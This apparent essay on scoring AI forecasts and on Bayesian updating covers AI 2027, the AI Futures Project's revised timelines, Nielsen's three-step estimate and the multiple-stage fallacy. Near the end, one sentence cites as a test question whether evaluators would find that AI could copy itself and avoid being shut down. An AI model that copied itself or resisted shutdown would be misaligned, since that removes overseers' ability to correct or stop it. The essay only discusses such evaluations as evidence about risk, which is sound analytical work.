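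Neither forecast has strictly failed so far. AI surpasses nearly everyone at some intellectual work, but the best models still get some questions wrong that people find easy. A scorer has to turn the words into a probability. Reading "centuries" as at most a 5 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 gives a penalty of at least 0.90 if it arrives by then, and perhaps close to zero if it doesn't. The evidence since 2008 has made the large penalty much more likely.

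Aaronson hedged his forecast better than he argued for it. He compared AI to unsolved mathematical problems, where even the best mathematicians cannot tell how far away a solution is. That uncertainty is a reason to give a very wide range of dates, not a late one. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in the comments on the post, accusing Aaronson of confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. The same argument rules out a confident early date. Shermer's test, whether the quiz-playing computer Watson knew that it had won, is even harder to score. No observation can settle the question unless he describes what a machine would do differently if it did know.

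The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has fared worse on at least one claim. According to Todd, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted, in July 2025, AI's recent progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". If that phrase means a chance of between 1 and 10 per cent, the penalty is above 0.8. However, picking out a critic's worst remark after the event creates a selection effect, as Smart's choice of Dickerson's best year did. A fair score for Marcus would need all his dated claims, including the ones he got right.

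### How AI 2027 has done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most closely watched forecast of recent years, is a story that describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. The writers aimed for predictive accuracy and included many numbers, but a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it has ten independent details and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten come true is 11 per cent. Some details may be much less likely than that. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the writers, says they had to choose one possibility for the AIs' goals, and he thinks they gave it a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. It therefore makes more sense to score the parts of the story separately than to score it as a whole.

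In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the story's predictions for 2025 by comparing its pace with that of real events. They estimated that progress on the numerical measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and found most of the other predictions on schedule. The story predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5 per cent, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

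The overall figure depends a good deal on method. It is 65 per cent when averaged over categories and 75 per cent when averaged over individual predictions, while the median is 84 per cent. Progress on time horizons was 66 per cent of the pace shown on the published graph, which contained an error, and 104 per cent of the pace the model actually implied. The assessment reports both figures, though few forecasters disclose the less favourable one. A strict judge would use the published graph, because forecasters could explain away almost any miss if they were allowed to substitute what they meant to publish.

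By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 per cent, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Some of the rise came from new data, but the forecasters had also removed old predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had turned out badly. Removing them is reasonable when estimating the current pace, but a score of the original forecast should count misses permanently. The story's prediction for mid-2026, that China would merge its AI projects and put extensive resources into catching up, had not come true either.

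### Dates that move

The AI Futures Project, which published the story, also keeps a record of when its members expect AI that can match top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. These are the median dates from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, with a row added for April 2026:

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
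|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

When the story came out, 2027 was the authors' most likely single year, but their median dates were later. A forecast with a long tail can peak in 2027 and still put most of its probability after that year. Several newspapers therefore compared different measures when they reported the longer timelines in early 2026 as a retreat from 2027. The dates did move later, though, by about two and a half years for Kokotajlo and three and a half for Lifland, in only nine months.

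AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why the forecasters shortened their timelines again in April 2026. They had cut their estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, based on new models and METR's revised tasks. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led to a much larger change. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as the one they now infer had less than a 4 per cent chance under even their most aggressive model.

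### Learning or protecting a theory

Forecasters can reasonably change their minds. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is a good example. He had seen fairly strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5 could have supported or weakened those arguments, and its time horizon was a little over 2 hours. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but not much faster, and revised his forecast.

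Much of the AI Futures Project's record also looks like learning, because its forecasters did things that people protecting a theory rarely do. They moved their dates both earlier and later, left the old dates public, and published the small probability their model had given the latest finding. They then asked why the model was wrong and admitted that they had reached no strong conclusion.

Some of the changes deserve more suspicion. Kokotajlo had thought AI would need a time horizon of three years to replace programmers. In April he lowered this to one year because a new model had impressed him. No measurement determines that number, so a forecaster can adjust it to fit almost any result. When a survey showed no rise in how much the public cared about AI, contrary to the story, the forecasters wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure. They may be right, but they would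 have had little reason to ask if the survey had matched their forecast. In August they also made all their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is sensible, but someone also needs to judge whether the condition was met, because otherwise the forecasters could use any delay to excuse a wrong forecast.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks the November change went too far and finds people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He argues that METR's report is about automating AI research and offers no evidence on whether automated researchers could quickly match experts in every other field. Someone who expected progress to stall at that step has no new reason to change their mind. This is a strong objection to the forecast for AI that matches top experts, and a weaker one to the forecast for automated researchers.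 Tadepalli also questions how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI.

Scoring every version of a forecast, weighted by how long it stood, can discourage convenient revisions. Suppose someone gives an event a 10 per cent chance for 21 months, raises this to 90 per cent for the last three, and the event happens. The squared error of their final forecast is 0.01, but their average over the two years is 0.71. Under this rule, forecasters do better if they update as soon as the evidence changes, and a late revision can't erase their earlier errors.

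The November forecast will be easy to score in January 2028 if the forecasters and their critics agree beforehand on a judge and on what counts as a deliberate slowdown. A forecaster who gave a 65 per cent chance that AI would match top experts by then will score 0.12 if it has and 0.42 if it hasn't. A doubter who gave a 5 per cent chance will score 0.90 if it has and almost zero if it hasn't.

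## How much a finding should change one's estimate

Scoring measures how well people forecast in the past. A watcher also has to decide how far a new finding should move their estimate, which depends partly on how probable the claim was before the finding.

### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low probability before anyone considers the evidence for them, need extraordinary evidence. He applies this standard to the claim that AI will improve itself at an exponential or hyperbolic rate until it exceeds people by as much as people exceed mice. He says it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible or that a few considerations point towards it. He finds that the two leading philosophical defences of the claim, by David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, do not meet this standard, and he thinks it should be uncontroversial that the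 claim is false.

Thorstad is right that a bold claim needs more support than a modest one. But calling a claim "extraordinary" doesn't specify how improbable it is, and he gives no figure. He also lists the claim's extraordinary nature as one of five reasons for doubt, alongside diminishing returns, bottlenecks, physical limits and the slow growth of intelligence relative to computing power. If the claim starts out improbable because growth usually meets obstacles like these, listing the obstacles as further reasons counts them twice.

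Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that people will build human-level AI, that AI smarter than any person will follow, and that this will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He says anyone who rejects this conclusion should explain what will stop the process. Improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, skill at designing AI might not bring other abilities with it, or a disaster or a deliberate decision might halt the work. He also says those who accept the conclusion should argue that none of this will happen. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will to continue, whereas Vinge (1993) thought competition was so strong that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built such AI first.

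Thorstad and Chalmers disagree partly about speed. Chalmers allows centuries for AI to reach human level and decades for each later step. If AI then doubled in intelligence every two years, a constant percentage growth rate, it would be over a hundred times as intelligent after 14 years, well within the decades Chalmers allows. Someone can therefore accept his conclusion and still think an explosion within months is very improbable.

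### Investigating, preparing and believing

Chalmers thinks that even a small chance of a singularity is a reason to study it. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he wrote that if there is a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. Two commentators objected that other topics, such as environmental catastrophe, were more important. Chalmers answered that there are enough people to think about all of them. Eden similarly warns society against a "policy vacuum" if there is any truth in the concerns about AI.

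These are arguments for studying the singularity, not for believing in it. A watcher needs separate thresholds for investigating, preparing and believing.

The threshold for investigating is low because research is cheap. At $300,000 each, a hundred researchers would cost $30 million a year. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, that spending is worthwhile as long as the work would bring benefits of at least $3 billion a year if a singularity occurs, a tiny sum compared with the world economy. The work might turn out to be useless, but as Chalmers points out, nobody can judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

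The threshold for preparing depends on the measure. A measure is worth taking when

> probability of a singularity > cost of the measure ÷ its benefit if a singularity comes

Thorstad discusses two measures that require very different levels of confidence in a singularity. Under a windfall clause, a technology company promises in advance to share any profits above some enormous level. This costs little unless the profits arrive, so even a small probability of a singularity is enough to justify it. The other measure is brain preservation, which some people hope would let a future AI revive them. Preserving a living person's brain kills them, so a healthy person would need to be extremely confident both that a singularity will happen and that the revival would work.

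High stakes can justify preparation, but they don't make a singularity more probable. Preparation also uses money that could do good elsewhere. Thorstad says the singularity hypothesis helped move charitable giving away from global health and development, which is a cost if the hypothesis is false.

The threshold for believing depends on evidence alone, and a probability above 50 per cent is a sensible minimum for saying one expects a singularity. People on opposite sides of this threshold may still agree about what to do. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). One of the sceptics thought policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 or 25 per cent, because both were "too damn high".

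### Nielsen's three steps

A watcher needs a starting estimate before any finding can change it. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, proposed a way to get one by splitting the singularity into three events:

- **A:** People build computers of at least human intelligence within a hundred years.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than people.
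- **C:** This transforms the world beyond recognition.

The probability of a singularity is then

> P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if B happens)

Nielsen gave each step a range of values that he thought a reasonable person might hold:

| Step | Widest range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B, if A happens | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C, if B happens | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
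| **Singularity** | **0.002 to 0.73** | **0.01 to 0.51** |

If the last step could also be as low as 0.1, the widest range would run from 0.001 to 0.73. That range is too wide to settle what to believe, but it does show that a person has to be pessimistic at every step to reach a figure even as low as 0.2 per cent.

Nielsen ruled out more extreme values because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80 per cent of the time. Nielsen thought anyone who gave step A a probability of 0.01 was claiming an insight into human thought that nobody had.

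Progress in AI since 2011 bears mainly on step A. If we raise that step to 0.9, the moderate range becomes 0.05 to 0.58. The bottom of the range more than quadruples while the top hardly moves, because the optimists already expected human-level AI. Capable AI systems should therefore raise pessimists' estimates much more than optimists'.

The two sides in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues also agreed about something close to step A. The typical member of each group gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The typical concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the typical sceptic expected this by 2450.

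### What can go wrong with a chain of steps

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It divides the outcome into ten steps, including inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and avoiding disruption from wars and pandemics. The estimates for the steps range from 16 to 95 per cent, and their product is 0.4 per cent.

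"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to reach an estimate of 0.4 per cent. As the paper notes, a framework with ten steps is almost bound to give a low answer. Its estimates for the steps average about 64 per cent, but even ten steps at 80 per cent each would give only 11 per cent. Its definition of transformative AGI also requires cheap robots, which AI doesn't need to speed up AI research, so 0.4 per cent would be a poor starting estimate for an intelligence explosion.

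Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 per cent chance, for a total of about 2 per cent. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. The example illustrates the errors to look for, but it doesn't show how often such reasoning goes wrong, because Yudkowsky picked it after the forecast had started to fail.

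Someone who favours middling probabilities when unsure may give every step in a chain 50 per cent, which makes the answer depend on the number of steps. Three steps give 12.5 per cent and ten give about 0.1 per cent, even if both chains describe the same event.

Another error is to leave out alternative routes. Nielsen's chain starts with intelligent computers, but Vinge had listed other routes and thought enhancing human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI. If the AI route has a 10 per cent chance and an independent route has 5 per cent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 14.5 per cent. Omitting the other routes matters less now that AI is so far ahead. A more important omission is the possibility that AI could transform the world without step B, if human researchers kept improving it steadily.

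The most serious error is to treat the steps as independent when they share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that intelligence is easy to engineer, in which case each of three steps has a 0.9 chance, and an even chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 0.1 chance. Looked at separately, every step has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying them gives 12.5 per cent. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

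> 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5 per cent

Success at the first step is evidence that intelligence is easy to engineer, so it raises the chance of success at the second step from 50 to 82 per cent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid these errors. They chose general steps that could cover many technical routes, and assumed that a world close to such AI would build chip factories faster and face a higher risk of war. But Yudkowsky points out that people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. Jeff Kaufman, whose own chain of estimates Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that his probabilities were already conditional, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. His reply is fair, because multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes proper account of the earlier steps. A useful check is to ask how surprising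 it would be if the first nine steps had happened and the tenth had not.

### Working through one update

Suppose a watcher gives a 20 per cent chance to feedback-driven acceleration, in which AI's contribution to research makes AI progress keep speeding up for several years, and an 80 per cent chance to steady growth. The watcher then learns that the doubling time of AI time horizons has fallen by another third on a fixed set of tasks. They judge that this had a 60 per cent chance of happening under acceleration and 20 per cent under steady growth, so the likelihood ratio is 3.

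Imagine 100 possible worlds. AI progress accelerates in 20 of them, and 12 of these show the faster doubling. It grows steadily in the other 80, and 16 of these show the faster doubling too. The watcher must be in one of the 28 worlds that show it, and 12 of those are accelerating, so the new estimate is 12 ÷ 28, or 43 per cent. The same calculation with odds is

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (20 ÷ 80) × 3 = 0.75

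Odds of 0.75 to 1 are a probability of 43 per cent. Because the observation is three times as likely under acceleration, the probability would be 75 per cent if the two hypotheses had started out equally probable. Giving 75 per cent when they had not is the kind of mistake that Schramm, in *Lecture 8*, calls the base rate fallacy, which means giving too much weight to specific information and forgetting the bigger picture.

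If the doubling time doesn't fall, the estimate should go down to 11 per cent, because that result fits eight of the accelerating worlds and 64 of the steady ones. Anyone who would raise their estimate after a positive result has to accept this reduction after a negative one.

Many exciting results should hardly change one's estimate. A new record on some test might have a 95 per cent chance under acceleration and a 90 per cent chance under steady growth, since models improve every year in both cases. The record would raise the estimated probability of acceleration only from 20 to 21 per cent.

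This arithmetic also gives a definite meaning to Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence:

| Starting estimate | After one finding with a ratio of 3 | Independent findings of this strength needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 2 |
| 1% | 3% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7 |

Someone who initially gives acceleration a 0.1 per cent chance may hardly react to an impressive result, yet accept the same likelihood ratio as someone who now thinks acceleration almost as likely as not. Their different starting estimates can explain the gap, so a small reaction is not necessarily a sign of stubbornness.

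Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to spend eight weeks looking for events before 2030 that would most change their views on the risk of catastrophe. One of the most informative questions was whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, close only about 5 per cent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. This helps explain why debate changes so few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in an earlier tournament failed to bring specialists and superforecasters much closer. Participants in the eight-week study also disagreed about what counts as strong evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted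 demonstrations.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also speeds up, and this result would have a likelihood ratio of 3 if it were the only evidence. Multiplying the odds by 3 would raise the estimate from 43 to 69 per cent, which is too much because the index and METR's time horizons measure many of the same AI models. If one unusually good group of models, or a temporary rise in spending, shortened the doubling time, it probably raised the index too.

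The correct question is how likely the second result was, given the first. Perhaps the index had a 90 per cent chance of speeding up under acceleration and a 75 per cent chance under steady growth, once the time horizons had already done so. The second likelihood ratio is then only 1.2:

| How the watcher treats the second measure | Second ratio | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As a copy of the first | 1 | 43% |
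| As mostly the same evidence | 1.2 | 47% |
| As fully independent | 3 | 69% |

Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the same mistake in a case where a family lost two babies to cot death. A paediatrician multiplied the probabilities as if the deaths were independent, although a first death can affect the chance of a second.

Opinions can also repeat evidence the watcher already has. When the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts in November 2026, it relied heavily on METR's report about Anthropic, so a watcher who has already counted the report should give the new forecasts little extra weight. Participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues said that their peers changing their minds would be highly informative. That is sensible only if the peers have evidence the participants haven't seen.

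A different kind of measurement would provide more independent evidence. A randomised trial of how much AI speeds up research compares teams working at the same time, so a general rise in spending would not produce the difference between them.

### Who gains from the answer

AI companies and their investors gain when people expect rapid progress. Critics who have spent years predicting failure have reputations to protect. These interests affect how much one can learn from either group's statements, but they don't show that the statements are false.

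Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a company would announce that AI is greatly speeding up its research if this were true, and a 70 per cent chance if it were not. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raises an estimate of 20 per cent only to about 25. If the chances of an outside auditor reporting the same thing are 90 and 30 per cent, the ratio is 3. For the same reason, we learn little when a critic who would call almost any result unimpressive dismisses a new one, but a good deal if they admit to being impressed.

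Statements that go against a person's interest are better evidence of what they believe than statements that serve it. Sanders worked at OpenAI, which aims to build transformative AI, when he co-wrote the paper that gave it less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. This is a good reason to think he meant it, but the paper's ten estimates could still be wrong.

Funding can influence who takes part in a study as well as what they say. Open Philanthropy paid for the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and its staff helped find the concerned experts. The researchers disclose this, and the arrangement suits a study of why people disagree. But it means the concerned group's final estimate of 20 per cent is not a fair measure of what AI experts in general believe.

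People on both sides also adjust their hypotheses after seeing results. A believer may explain slow economic growth by saying that the benefits of AI don't show up in GDP. Eden describes critics who dismiss each new AI ability as a minor application of older technology. Either explanation may be right in a particular case. But if a hypothesis can explain a result and its opposite equally well, neither result is evidence for it.

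Thorstad partly avoided this problem by asking his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Someone who shares his view but thinks METR's time horizons are too narrow to qualify should say which measure would be broad enough.

### A list to agree in advance

Believers and doubters can prevent many of these arguments by agreeing beforehand what would change their estimates. For feedback-driven acceleration, a list to check at the end of 2028 might be:

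| Observation | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of time horizons on a fixed set of tasks | Falls by another third | Stays the same or gets longer |
| Time for the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability to halve | Drops below six months, without faster growth in staff or chips | Stays at nine months or more |
| Rise in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index | Above 15% for several models in a row | Stays below 10% |
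| Randomised comparison of research teams with and without AI | Teams with AI make discoveries several times as fast | Little difference |

The list leaves out record scores, famous proofs, higher spending and the share of code that AI writes, because all of these are likely under steady growth too.

Before the results arrive, each person should write down how probable each outcome is under acceleration and under steady growth. They should also agree which rows depend on the same evidence. The first and third rows, for example, both depend on how well the newest models do on tests, so if both come out positive, the second positive result should count for much less than it would alone.
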